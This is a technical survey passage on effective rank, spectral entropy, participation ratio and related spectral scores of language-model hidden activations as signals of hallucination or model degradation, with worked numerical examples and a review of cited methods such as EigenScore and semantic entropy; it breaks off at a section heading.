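# Effective rank and spectral entropy of hidden activations as signs of unreliable language-model output

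## Hidden activations, their spectrum and what counts as unreliable output

Effective rank and spectral entropy are closely related measures calculated from the vectors that a language model computes while it reads or writes text. Both are large when those vectors vary in many directions and small when they vary in only a few. Researchers have proposed them as low-compute warning signs that an answer is false or that further training has damaged the model. Calculating them requires access to the model's internals, but no reference answer.

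Researchers disagree about whether effective rank and spectral entropy rise or fall when a model's output is unreliable. Some expect the activation vectors to spread over more directions, while others expect them to concentrate in fewer. Part of the disagreement arises because research groups build the activation matrix from different vectors and define unreliable output differently.

### From tokens to an activation matrix

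A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector using the vectors of earlier tokens, so "bank" gets a different vector after "river" than after "savings". The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden activation, or hidden state. Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model from Alibaba, has 28 layers and 1,024 numbers in each vector, so a text of 100 tokens produces 2,800 hidden activations.

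The model uses the last token's vector at the final layer to compute a probability for every possible next token. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* that this vector can draw on the whole preceding text. Many researchers therefore use it to represent the entire text. To write an answer, the model picks a next token, appends it and repeats. If it picks at random according to the probabilities, which is called sampling, the same question can produce different answers on different runs. A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary.

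An activation matrix is a stack of such vectors. With $N$ vectors of $D$ numbers each, it has $N$ rows and $D$ columns. Some authors put the vectors in the columns instead, which doesn't change the singular values.

### Round and flattened clouds

Each row of the matrix is a point in space. If each row has two numbers, the points form a flat scatter that may be round or long and thin. The scatter can have either shape in 1,024 dimensions too.

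The covariance matrix describes the shape of this cloud. To get it, subtract the average vector from every row (a step called centring) and call the result $\tilde H$. The covariance is then

$$C = \frac{1}{N}\tilde H^\top \tilde H .$$

The eigenvectors of the covariance matrix are the perpendicular axes of the cloud, and each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the points along its axis. The singular values $\sigma_i$ are computed directly from the activation matrix. For a centred matrix $\lambda_i = \sigma_i^2/N$, so each singular value is proportional to the standard deviation of the points along its axis. The full list of eigenvalues or singular values is called the spectrum.

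The four points (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) form a flattened cloud. The eigenvalues are 4.5 and 0.5, so the long axis has 90% of the variance. The singular values are about 4.24 and 1.41, so the long axis has only 75% of their sum. The points (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2) form a round cloud, and each axis has half of the total by either measure. Effective rank measures how many directions a cloud uses, and it is close to one for a very flat cloud and exactly two for the round one.

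Real clouds can be far flatter than that. Wang (2026), in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, measured Qwen3-0.6B as released and found that a single direction held 99.5% of the variance at layer 14, while the leading direction at the last layer held 13.4%. The concentration at layer 14 comes from massive activations, which are very large values in a few coordinates of a few tokens. Since nothing was wrong with the model, a flattened cloud does not by itself prove that there is a problem.

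The product in the other order, $HH^\top$, is the Gram matrix, an $N \times N$ table of the dot products between the vectors. Its non-zero eigenvalues are the squares of the non-zero singular values of $H$. When a text has 50 tokens and each vector has thousands of numbers, using the Gram matrix saves computation because it is only $50 \times 50$. An $N \times N$ matrix has at most $N$ non-zero eigenvalues, so ten vectors can span at most ten directions, however many numbers each vector contains.

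### Four ways to fill the matrix

The same formula measures something different depending on which vectors go in.

| Vectors in the matrix | Most directions possible | What a wide spread means |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens of one text, at one layer | Number of tokens | The tokens of this text have varied vectors |
| Last tokens of several sampled answers to one question | Number of answers | The answers differ from one another |
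| One token at several layers of a single pass | Number of layers | The vector changes direction between layers |
| Tokens from many prompts, at one layer | Length of the vector | The model uses many directions across its inputs |

(The limits assume fewer vectors than coordinates in the first three rows, and more in the last.)

For a single text, effective rank depends heavily on the layer measured. Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, centred the token vectors of multiple-choice prompts at a series of depths in 14 models. Effective rank started high, fell to a minimum somewhere in the middle of the network and rose again towards the end, so a reading from a middle layer will be low even on an ordinary prompt. Text length also affects such measures. Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues (2026), in *D-Score*, count the singular values within a fixed factor of the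 largest. They note that this count cannot exceed the number of tokens and may rise simply because a text is long or complex.

The sampled-answer matrix is built from several answers to the same question. In *INSIDE*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) sample ten answers and take the middle layer's activation vector for the last token of each. When the answers agree in meaning, the vectors are highly correlated and most eigenvalues of their covariance are close to zero, but more of the eigenvalues are sizeable when the answers diverge.

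Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty*, also tried to detect hallucinations from a single answer. They slid a window of three consecutive layers through Llama-2-7b-chat, an open model from Meta, computed the effective rank in each window and averaged the results. The average stayed near 1.9, out of a possible 3, across responses, which leaves little variation for a detector to use.

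A matrix built from many prompts describes the model as a whole rather than any one answer. Wang ran 256 held-out texts through Qwen3-0.6B and stacked about 31,000 token vectors into a matrix, while Li and colleagues keep only the last token's vector from each text. One false answer among hundreds of texts would barely change the effective rank or spectral entropy of such a matrix. A change to the model itself can, which is why this kind of matrix appears in studies of training and hardly at all in studies of hallucination.

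In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) show the difference by applying one entropy formula to two of these matrices. Their prompt entropy measures the tokens of a single prompt, and a low value means the tokens are largely redundant. Their dataset entropy measures the average vectors of many prompts, and a low value means the model hardly separates one input from another. They derive a link between the two under certain conditions, but it concerns how fast dataset entropy can grow when prompt entropy is extreme for every prompt, and it doesn't let us infer one value from the other. So an experiment showing that spread across sampled answers predicts errors gives no evidence about whether spread within a text does too.

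### Kinds of unreliability

Hallucination here means fluent output that is false or unsupported by the evidence supplied with the task. This definition covers several failures with different causes, and there is no reason to expect them all to affect the spectrum in the same way.

Some wrong answers are arbitrary, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) call these confabulations in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug Sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is not, although the instructions are identical. Repeated sampling exposes confabulations because the answers vary.

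Models give other wrong answers consistently, for instance because the training data contained a common misconception. Ten samples then all contain the same mistake, and their vectors can lie as close together as those of a correct answer. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) calls these errors "stubborn hallucinations". Some occur even though the model has the relevant knowledge. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) sort false answers by how certain the model is and by whether it can produce the right answer when asked directly. They report rates of 9% to 43% for confident errors made despite available knowledge.

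Papers define "confabulation" differently. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) use it only for a committed error that persists under every rewording, instruction and sampling setting they try. This is close to the opposite of what Farquhar and colleagues mean by the term. Kim, Gal and colleagues call an error that some rewording corrects a "semantic illusion", and they do not count expressed uncertainty, such as "I don't know", as hallucination.

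Whether expressed uncertainty counts as an error affects a detector's measured performance. In the audit by Kim and colleagues, only 35% of papers with "hallucination" in the title defined it as a confident or plausible error. When they ran seven uncertainty-based detectors, the average score was 0.61 for expressed uncertainty, 0.54 for errors that no rewording fixed, and 0.43 for errors that at least one rewording fixed. A benchmark that marks "I don't know" as wrong gives a detector credit for flagging it, even though any reader can see that the model hasn't committed to an answer.

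Output can also be unreliable when it is true but unsupported by the source document, such as a summary that adds a correct fact that is not in the source. Raimondi and colleagues test both factual errors and unsupported claims. They use FAVA-Annotation, a collection of model outputs with factual errors marked, and RAGTruth, where annotators compared responses with the passages the model had received.

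Incoherent or repetitive text is also a fault, though it may contain no false claim. In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025) separate such faults by introducing them deliberately. They start from a correct exchange, such as a question about 46 × 53 and the answer 2438, and alter it in one of five ways: they change the number, insert a hedge like "probably", pair the answer with an unrelated question, repeat the answer with conflicting numbers, or cut it off early. Only the changed number is a plain factual error. Li and colleagues found that models at the very start of training also produced repetitive text that ignored its context, at the same stage as the models' vectors collapsed onto a few directions.

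Finally, the whole model may have got worse. Wang deliberately damaged Qwen3-0.6B, in one case by training it repeatedly on the same eight examples. Its loss on fresh text, which is higher when the model gives lower probability to the words that actually come next, rose to 4.43, compared with 2.53 for a healthy run. A monitor for this kind of damage compares versions of a model rather than checking individual answers.

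### Measuring a detector

Most studies of hallucination report a detector's quality as its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen bad output a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. Ties count as half. Suppose three false answers score 9, 6 and 4, and two correct answers score 5 and 2. The false answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairings of a false answer with a correct one (4 against 5 is the exception), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect detector gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5.

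The same formula can give quite different AUROCs. With ten sampled answers per question, Wang and colleagues got an average AUROC of 0.76 from effective rank on Llama-2-7b-chat. With three-layer windows on the same model, they got about 0.57.

Values below 0.5 mean that the detector tends to rank outputs the wrong way round. On arithmetic answers repeated with conflicting numbers, Yeats and colleagues report 0.99 for spectral entropy and 0.00 for another spectral score, the average logarithm of the Gram matrix's eigenvalues. The second score separates the two groups perfectly but ranks them in the wrong order. Flipping its sign would fix this, but a user would have to know beforehand to expect this fault.

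A detector can have a respectable AUROC and still miss most hallucinated texts. Raimondi and colleagues' best AUROC on FAVA-Annotation is 0.67, with Llama-3-8B. At a threshold that wrongly flags about 5% of sound texts, the detector catches 18% of hallucinated ones. The labels are also imperfect. Wang and colleagues count an answer as correct if its wording overlaps enough with a reference answer, so their AUROC measures agreement with that rule.

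Some detectors are supervised, meaning they learn from outputs labelled good or bad. These are usually probes, simple classifiers that take hidden activations as input. Unsupervised detectors, such as effective rank, apply a fixed formula instead. A probe can use any pattern that separates its training examples, but that pattern may not hold on other data. In tests by Farquhar and colleagues, a probe averaged 0.687 and did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset from the test questions. Their own unsupervised method, which groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how evenly they are spread across the groups, averaged 0.790. *PARALLAX* (2026) reports a mean of 0.878 across twelve models for a trained probe called SAPLMA on the HaluBench benchmark. The datasets differ, so these figures can't be used to tell which approach is better.

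An unsupervised formula can still depend on labels, because someone has to choose the layer, the alarm threshold and whether high or low values count as bad, and may use labels to do so. Raimondi and colleagues report the best-performing layer for each model, and say that anyone deploying the score should set the layer and thresholds using separate calibration data. Yeats and colleagues give the highest AUROC found across 32 layers for every result. The best of 32 noisy figures will tend to overstate the method's performance, so such numbers are better read as a ceiling than as what a user would get on new questions.

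## What participation ratio, effective rank and spectral entropy measure

The ordinary rank of a matrix counts every axis along which a cloud of vectors varies, however slightly, which makes it nearly useless for hidden activations. When Wang overtrained Qwen3-0.6B on eight repeated examples, the covariance matrix kept its full rank of 1,024 throughout. *Covariance Kernels on Unordered Pair Spaces*, a 2026 statistics paper, distinguishes the number of directions above a tolerance from how broadly the variance spreads over them.

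Participation ratio and effective rank are counts of the second sort, in which an axis with little variance adds little. Both start from each axis's share of the total variance,

$$p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j},$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. A cloud with eigenvalues 5, 2, 2 and 1 has shares of 50%, 20%, 20% and 10%. Its rank is four, but it is clearly less round than a cloud with four equal eigenvalues. Del Giudice (2020) describes the aim as finding an equivalent number of perpendicular dimensions with equal variance. That number need not be whole, and the measures differ in how they arrive at it.

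### Participation ratio

The participation ratio is the squared sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}.$$

For 5, 2, 2 and 1 this is 100/34, or 2.94. Political scientists use the same formula to count the "effective number of parties" in a parliament, so four parties with 50%, 20%, 20% and 10% of the seats count as 2.94 parties.

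The participation ratio comes from the physics of disordered materials. In a perfect crystal a vibration spreads through the whole lattice, but in a glass it may involve only some of the atoms. Bell and Dean (1970), in *Atomic vibrations in vitreous silica*, found that vibrations in silica glass generally extended less far than those in crystals, and were most localised at high frequencies and near the edges of frequency bands. The participation ratio originally gave the fraction of sites that take part in a vibration, according to *Moments of the inverse participation ratio for the Laplacian* (2015). Physicists often use the reciprocal instead. If site $n$ moves with amplitude $a_n$, the version in *Heat transport and phonon localization in mass-disordered harmonic crystals* (2009) is $\sum a_n^4 / (\sum a_n^2)^2$. It equals 1 when a single site moves and 1/100 when 100 sites move equally.

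Neuroscientists kept the formula and replaced the squared amplitudes with the eigenvalues of the covariance of neural activity. *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* (2020) gives a practical reason for using this measure: the usual alternative, counting how many axes together hold, say, 95% of the variance, depends on an arbitrary cutoff. Litwin-Kumar and colleagues used the participation ratio in 2017 to define the dimension of a neural representation. According to *Differential Functionalism* (2026), they showed that this dimension peaks at levels of connectivity matching those observed in the cerebellum and in the fruit fly's Kenyon cells.

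The physicists' participation ratio depends on which atoms move, so the choice of sites matters. The eigenvalue version stays the same when the coordinate system is rotated, because eigenvalues measure how far a cloud of points spreads along its own axes.

The participation ratio equals the rank when all the non-zero eigenvalues are equal. If one of $n$ equal eigenvalues then shrinks without reaching zero, the value falls somewhere between $n-1$ and $n$, which is why *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) calls it "softer" than the rank. Eigenvalues of 1, 1 and 0.5, for example, give 2.78. Another way to write it makes the penalty for unevenness explicit:

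$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{r}{1 + s^2/\mu^2},$$

where $r$ is the rank and $\mu$ and $s^2$ are the mean and variance of the non-zero eigenvalues. For 5, 2, 2 and 1 the mean is 2.5 and the variance is 2.25, so the rank of 4 is divided by 1.36.

The participation ratio also takes little compute, because it doesn't require calculating the individual eigenvalues. Their sum equals the sum of the covariance matrix's diagonal entries, and the sum of their squares equals the sum of the squares of all the matrix's entries.

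### Spectral entropy and effective rank

Spectral entropy applies Shannon's formula for uncertainty to the same shares:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i .$$

Spectral entropy measures how uncertain we are about which axis a randomly chosen unit of the cloud's variance belongs to. If one axis holds nearly all the variance, the entropy is near zero. If $k$ axes hold equal shares, the entropy is $\log k$, the highest value possible with $k$ axes. For variances of 5, 2, 2 and 1, the four terms are about 0.35, 0.32, 0.32 and 0.23 with natural logarithms, and they sum to 1.22.

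Effective rank is the exponential of the entropy, $e^H$. This turns $\log k$ back into $k$, so the result can be read as a number of directions, 3.39 in the example. Because $e^H$ always increases with $H$, both measures put any set of texts in the same order and give a detector the same AUROC. Averages can differ, because the exponential of the average entropy isn't the average effective rank.

Roy and Vetterli (2007) introduced effective rank for signal processing in *The Effective Rank*. Engineers sometimes need to adjust parameters until a matrix loses rank, for instance to align several recordings with unknown offsets. Rank changes only in whole steps, so a gradient-based search has no slope to follow, whereas effective rank can take any value from one up to the full rank. Roy and Vetterli tested it on locating diffusive sources from a few measurements. Minimising either effective rank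 or the smallest singular value gave the right parameter when there was no noise. With noise, the smallest singular value gave essentially no indication of the right parameter, but effective rank still worked.

They also proved several properties that matter for hidden activations:

- Effective rank is at least one, and reaches one only if a single direction holds everything.
- It never exceeds the rank, and equals it only if all the non-zero values are equal.
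- Multiplying the whole matrix by a constant, transposing it or rotating it makes no difference.
- For two covariance matrices, the effective rank of the sum is at most the sum of the effective ranks.

Their worked example is a 4 × 4 covariance matrix in which neighbouring variables have correlation $\rho$. The matrix has rank four for every $\rho$ between −1 and 1. Its effective rank is also four when $\rho = 0$, but by their formula it falls to 3.08 at $\rho = 0.5$ and 1.49 at $\rho = 0.9$.

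Roy and Vetterli interpret the exponential of an entropy as a count of directions, using a result that L. L. Campbell published in 1960. For example, $R$ independent random vectors, each with variances 5, 2, 2 and 1 along four axes, give $4^R$ products that use one coordinate from each vector. Most of these products have very little variance. Campbell's result implies that as $R$ grows, roughly $3.39^R$ of them are enough to approximate the whole collection with a relative error that approaches zero. Each vector therefore contributes an average of 3.39 significant dimensions out of four.

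Some papers calculate the entropy from the Gram matrix and call it matrix entropy. The covariance matrix gives the same result, as long as the same vectors are used and are centred for both matrices or for neither.

### One family of counts

Participation ratio and effective rank belong to a family based on the entropies of the mathematician Alfréd Rényi. For an order $\alpha$, the corresponding number of directions is

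$$N_\alpha = \left(\sum_i p_i^\alpha\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)} .$$

At order 0 every non-zero share counts as 1, so $N_0$ is the rank. The formula has no direct value at order 1, but it approaches the effective rank there. Order 2 gives the participation ratio. As the order goes to infinity only the largest share matters, and the limit is

$$N_\infty = \frac{1}{p_1} = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\lambda_1},$$

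where $\lambda_1$ is the largest eigenvalue. This is the stable rank, the total variance divided by the variance of the leading axis. It is 2 for the spectrum 5, 2, 2, 1.

Raising the order gives more weight to large shares, so the count can only fall or stay the same. When all four measures use the same eigenvalues,

$$\text{stable rank} \le \text{participation ratio} \le \text{effective rank} \le \text{rank}.$$

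The participation ratio is at least the stable rank because no share exceeds $p_1$, so $\sum p_i^2$ cannot exceed $p_1$. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) uses Jensen's inequality to show that the participation ratio is at most the effective rank. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so $\log \sum p_i \cdot p_i \ge \sum p_i \log p_i$. The effective rank is at most the rank because entropy is highest when the non-zero shares are equal, and its exponential then equals the rank. All four measures agree when the non-zero eigenvalues are equal.

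The requirement to use the same eigenvalues is easy to break. *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO* (Gan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports effective rank, participation ratio and stable rank for the hidden activations of a small web-browsing agent. Its formulas use covariance eigenvalues for the first two and the activation matrix itself for stable rank. Centring the vectors only for the covariance can break the chain.

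The three spectra below show how much the measures can differ. The last has one eigenvalue of 50 and a hundred eigenvalues of 0.5, so half of the variance lies along one axis and the other half is spread evenly over the other hundred.

| Measure | 5, 2, 2, 1 | 1000, 2, 2, 1 | 50 and a hundred of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 2 | 1.005 | 2 |
| Participation ratio | 2.94 | 1.01 | 3.96 |
| Effective rank, from eigenvalues | 3.39 | 1.04 | 20 |
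| Effective rank, from singular values | 3.83 | 1.58 | 89 |
| Rank | 4 | 4 | 101 |

In the long-tailed case, participation ratio and effective rank differ by a factor of five. Each small axis has a share of 0.5%, which adds only 0.000025 to the sum of squares, so even a hundred such axes hardly affect the participation ratio. The same share adds about 0.026 to the entropy, and a hundred such axes add 2.65. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), which applies both measures to embeddings of model-generated text, gives the same explanation for why the two usually agree in direction but can differ in size.

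Neither the participation ratio nor effective rank is the correct count in general. *BenchScope* (2026) uses the participation ratio to estimate how many separate abilities a set of AI benchmarks measures, because overcounting would make the set look broader than it is. Effective rank might be better for an early warning based on hidden activations, because the participation ratio could miss trouble if it first appears as many small new directions. However, effective rank would also pick up harmless noise in the tail of the spectrum.

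Von Neumann entropy, the quantum-mechanical version of Shannon entropy, is order 1, as Skean and colleagues state. A footnote by Yeats and colleagues mistakenly assigns it to order 2, which is called collision entropy. This doesn't affect their calculations, which use order 1 and label it Shannon entropy. Smaller eigenvalues contribute less at larger orders, because raising a small share to a higher power shrinks it relative to a large one. An appendix by Skean and colleagues mistakenly says that smaller eigenvalues contribute more.

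### Eigenvalues or singular values

Two papers that cite Roy and Vetterli can report very different effective ranks for the same vectors, because Roy and Vetterli defined the measure on the singular values of any matrix. The singular values of the covariance matrix are the variances $\lambda_i$, while those of the activation matrix, $\sigma_i$, reflect standard deviations.

Gan and colleagues use the covariance eigenvalues. Wang and colleagues use the singular values of the activation matrix, as does RankMe, a version other researchers introduced for image models. RankMe also skips the centring step.

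Squaring increases the ratio between large and small values. In the eigenvalue spectrum 1000, 2, 2, 1, the leading axis has about 22 times the standard deviation of the next axis, but 500 times the variance. It accounts for 89% of the sum of the singular values and 99.5% of the sum of the eigenvalues. The effective rank is therefore 1.58 when computed from singular values and 1.04, close to its minimum of one, when computed from eigenvalues.

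Effective rank can be much higher when computed from singular values, as in RankMe, than from covariance eigenvalues. At layer 14 of the unmodified Qwen3-0.6B, where one direction holds 99.5% of the variance, Wang measured an effective rank of 1.06 from the covariance eigenvalues and 120 from RankMe. Centring explains almost none of this difference, since a centred version of RankMe gave 121. Taking square roots of the eigenvalues can produce a difference this large. In an idealised spectrum with the other 0.5% of the variance spread evenly over the remaining 1,023 directions, it would cut the leading direction's share from 99.5% to 31% and raise the effective rank from 1.07 to 227.

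So an effective rank near one at a middle layer may mean only that the formula gives the other directions almost no weight, not that they are empty. The eigenvalue version would also be poor at detecting a further collapse at that layer, because it is already close to its minimum.

The singular-value version is always at least as large as the eigenvalue version. This follows from the participation ratio calculated with unsquared singular values:

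$$\frac{\left(\sum_i \sigma_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2} .$$

Because $\sigma_i^2$ is proportional to $\lambda_i$, this expression equals the order-½ count $N_{1/2}$ of the eigenvalue shares, so it is at least as large as the eigenvalue effective rank, which has order 1. It also equals the order-2 count of the singular-value shares, so it cannot exceed their effective rank. For eigenvalues 5, 2, 2 and 1, the eigenvalue effective rank is 3.39, this expression is 3.68, and the singular-value effective rank is 3.83.

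Skean and colleagues claim to prove the opposite, that the singular-value effective rank is a lower bound on the exponential of matrix entropy. Eigenvalues of 5, 2, 2 and 1 are a counterexample, because they give an effective rank of 3.83 and an exponential of matrix entropy of 3.39. The proof assumes that each eigenvalue is the square of a singular value and that both sets of values sum to one. This is possible only if there is a single non-zero value, because squaring positive numbers below one makes their sum smaller. The error doesn't change any entropy they measured, but it makes the theorem unreliable for converting one paper's numbers into another's.

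The participation ratio has the same ambiguity. In *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning*, Ratzon and Barak (2025) compute it from covariance eigenvalues for hidden activations. For a matrix that maps inputs to predictions, their main text uses unsquared singular values for a simpler expression, but their appendix defines the measure for weight matrices with squared ones. Names also vary, and *Differential Functionalism* calls the participation ratio "effective rank". A reported value is therefore hard to interpret without its formula.

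Campbell's result applies most naturally to variances, so the eigenvalue version has a clearer meaning as a number of significant dimensions. The singular-value version keeps more of its range when one direction dominates, which matters more if the goal is to detect changes.

### Log-determinants and threshold counts

Two other spectral scores appear often in work on hallucination, and they behave quite differently from effective rank. One is the log-determinant, usually divided by the number of eigenvalues:

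$$\frac{1}{m}\log\det G = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\lambda_i ,$$

where $G$ is the $m \times m$ Gram matrix and the $\lambda_i$ are now its eigenvalues. The determinant is the squared volume of the slanted box that the vectors span. Yeats and colleagues test this as the "hidden score", which an earlier detector called LLM-Check introduced for the tokens of a single text. The EigenScore of Chen and colleagues applies a similar formula to the covariance of several sampled answers.

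The other is the threshold count that Raimondi and colleagues call the D-Score. It is the number of singular values for which

$$\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_i} \le \tau ,$$

with a threshold $\tau$ above 1. In terms of eigenvalues, the condition is $\lambda_i \ge \lambda_1/\tau^2$. With $\tau = 2$, the spectrum 5, 2, 2, 1 has a cutoff of 1.25 and a count of three.

Changing one part of that spectrum at a time shows what each score depends on.

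| Spectrum | Effective rank, from eigenvalues | Mean log eigenvalue | Count with τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 2, 2, 1 | 3.39 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Largest raised to 1000 | 1.04 | 2.07 | 1 |
| Smallest cut to 0.001 | 2.71 | −0.98 | 3 |
| All multiplied by 100 | 3.39 | 5.35 | 3 |

Effective rank and the log-determinant can move in opposite directions, although papers often describe both as measures of how "diffuse" the activations are. When only the largest eigenvalue grows, effective rank falls because the cloud of activations becomes more elongated, and the log-determinant rises because the cloud's volume increases.

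The log-determinant also depends on the vectors' overall scale. If all of a model's vectors become ten times longer, the eigenvalues grow by a factor of 100 and the mean log eigenvalue rises by 4.6, although the shape of the cloud stays the same. Effective rank, participation ratio, stable rank and the threshold count don't change.

Very small eigenvalues strongly affect the log-determinant. Cutting the smallest eigenvalue again, from 0.001 to 0.000001, lowers the mean log from −0.98 to −2.70, while effective rank barely changes, from 2.71 to 2.70. The logarithm of a zero eigenvalue is minus infinity, so implementations add a small constant to every eigenvalue. Wang and colleagues use 0.001 for EigenScore, as its developers recommend, so a zero eigenvalue contributes about −6.9. When sampled answers nearly coincide, that constant can determine much of the score.

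This sensitivity may explain why spectral entropy rose and the log-determinant fell when Yeats and colleagues repeated an answer with conflicting numbers. Duplicating every vector in a matrix exactly would double the existing eigenvalues and add new ones equal to zero, so the entropy would stay the same and the log-determinant would drop to minus infinity. Repeated text gives near-duplicates. The small differences between them can raise the entropy a little, while the many tiny eigenvalues lower the average logarithm of the eigenvalues.

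The threshold count can jump because the largest singular value sets the cutoff for all the others. With $\tau = 2$ and eigenvalues 5, 2, 2, 1, the count is three, and it stays at three when the first eigenvalue rises to 8. Raising it from 8 to 8.1 puts both eigenvalues of 2 below the cutoff and drops the count to one, while effective rank only moves from 2.92 to 2.91. The count is also the same whether ten directions fall below the cutoff or a thousand.

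The count takes little compute, because an algorithm can find the singular values from the largest down and stop at the first one that fails the test. Raimondi and colleagues prove that the count is at most $\tau^2$ times the stable rank. Every counted axis has a variance of at least $\lambda_1/\tau^2$, so a large count requires a large total variance relative to that of the leading axis. The bound is loose, giving 8 for the example, where the count is 3 and there are only four axes.

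### What the spectrum leaves out

All these scores depend only on the list of eigenvalues or singular values, which doesn't include the directions themselves. Consider two clouds of four points in four-dimensional space:

- Cloud A: (2, 0, 0, 0), (−2, 0, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0, 0) and (0, −2, 0, 0)
- Cloud B: (0, 0, 2, 0), (0, 0, −2, 0), (0, 0, 0, 2) and (0, 0, 0, −2)

Both clouds have two eigenvalues of 2 and two of zero, so their effective rank is 2, and every other score in this family is also the same for both. But the clouds do not vary along any common direction. If the first two coordinates encoded the date and place of an event and the last two encoded punctuation and sentence length, the clouds would carry different information despite having identical scores. The model's next-token probabilities might also depend on only one pair of coordinates. This possibility motivates Fisher effective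 rank, which is based on how the output responds to small changes in the activations.

The order of the vectors is missing too. Shuffling the rows of an activation matrix leaves its singular values unchanged, so once a model has produced the vectors for a text, no score here depends on which token came first. (Shuffling the words before the model reads them is different, because that changes the vectors.)

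The scores depend on how similar the vectors are, which a list of probabilities doesn't show. *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Prakash and Dontabhaktuni, 2026) compares a model that assigns equal probability to the words "shame" and "guilt" with one that assigns equal probability to "shame" and "table". The entropy of the word probabilities is one bit in both cases. But in SmolLM-360M, the vectors for "shame" and "guilt" have a cosine similarity of about 0.60, while those for "shame" and "table" are nearly perpendicular.

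For two uncentred vectors of length one with similarity $g$, the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix are $1+g$ and $1-g$. "Shame" and "guilt", with a similarity of 0.60, therefore have an effective rank of 1.65 from eigenvalues, or 1.89 from singular values, while "shame" and "table" come close to 2. Any other pair with a similarity of 0.60 would have the same effective rank, whether the words were synonyms, opposites, or a right and a wrong answer. Effective rank matches the number of semantic categories among sampled answers only if different meanings have perpendicular vectors and each category has equal weight. This is a reason for caution about Wang and colleagues' suggestion that it gives the "effective number of semantic categories".

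Effective rank and participation ratio can also exceed the number of variables needed to describe points on a curved shape. Points spread evenly around a circle have two equal covariance eigenvalues and therefore an effective rank of 2, although a single angle specifies each point. *Dimension of activity in random neural networks* (2022) describes the participation ratio as a linear notion of dimension, roughly the size of the flat subspace needed to hold the activity without much distortion.

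Even the shape of the spectrum can be only partly recovered from one number. The long-tailed cloud with one eigenvalue of 50 and a hundred of 0.5 has an effective rank of 20, the same as a cloud that spreads equally in 20 dimensions, but their participation ratios are 3.96 and 20. Reporting both measures would distinguish a dominant direction with a long tail from an even spread, and would take almost no extra computation once the eigenvalues are available.

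## The view that spread across sampled answers shows uncertainty

The most direct argument for using effective rank to detect errors relies on sampling several answers to the same question. When a model has learned a fact well, nearly all of its probability goes to answers that state the fact, so repeated samples have the same meaning. When it hasn't, the probability is spread over several plausible answers and the samples disagree. Activation vectors should line up when the answers agree and point in different directions when they disagree, so a high effective rank across samples would be a warning of error.

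This approach works only if models are wrong more often when their answers disagree, and if the spread of the vectors increases with that disagreement.

### Semantic entropy and EigenScore

One simple measure of a model's uncertainty is the entropy of the probabilities it assigns to whole answers. This counts wordings, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" add to the entropy as if they were rival answers. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced semantic entropy to solve this problem. A second language model judges which sampled answers imply one another, and the method pools the probabilities of answers with the same meaning:

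$$SE = -\sum_c P(c)\log P(c),$$

where $P(c)$ is the total probability of the answers in cluster $c$. A discrete version uses the fraction of samples in each cluster instead. Pooling should also reduce the influence of unimportant words, but Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar acknowledge that the probabilities still give too much weight to words that don't carry the answer. The average AUROC of 0.790 that Farquhar and colleagues reported in 2024 comes from this method, and it is good evidence that disagreement between samples goes with error.

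Chen and colleagues replaced the clusters with hidden activations in 2024. They argued that the activations hold detailed information about meaning that is lost when the model turns them into words, and that using them removes the need for a second model. Their EigenScore for $K$ answers is

$$\Sigma = Z^\top J Z, \qquad E = \frac{1}{K}\log\det(\Sigma + \alpha I).$$

Each column of $Z$ is one answer's vector, and $\alpha$ is the constant 0.001 described earlier. The matrix $J$ subtracts from each vector the average of its own coordinates. It doesn't subtract the average of the answers' vectors, so ten identical answers still produce one large eigenvalue.

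Chen and colleagues justify the formula by noting that the entropy of a Gaussian distribution is half the log-determinant of its covariance, plus a constant. The connection is loose because ten vectors of 4,096 numbers span at most ten directions. Their full covariance matrix therefore has a determinant of zero, and the Gaussian formula gives minus infinity.

EigenScore's AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.84 across four sets of questions on LLaMA-7B, LLaMA-13B and OPT-6.7B, when word overlap with a reference answer decided which answers were correct. The AUROC of lexical similarity, the average word overlap between the sampled answers, ranged from 0.74 to 0.84. EigenScore did better on three of the question sets. On TriviaQA, where most answers are one or two words long, lexical similarity did slightly better for both LLaMA models.

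These EigenScore results include feature clipping, which cuts off the highest and lowest 0.2% of each coordinate's values. Chen and colleagues intended it to make the model less likely to repeat a wrong answer confidently. In their comparisons, it raised EigenScore's AUROC by about 0.01.

### Computing effective-rank uncertainty

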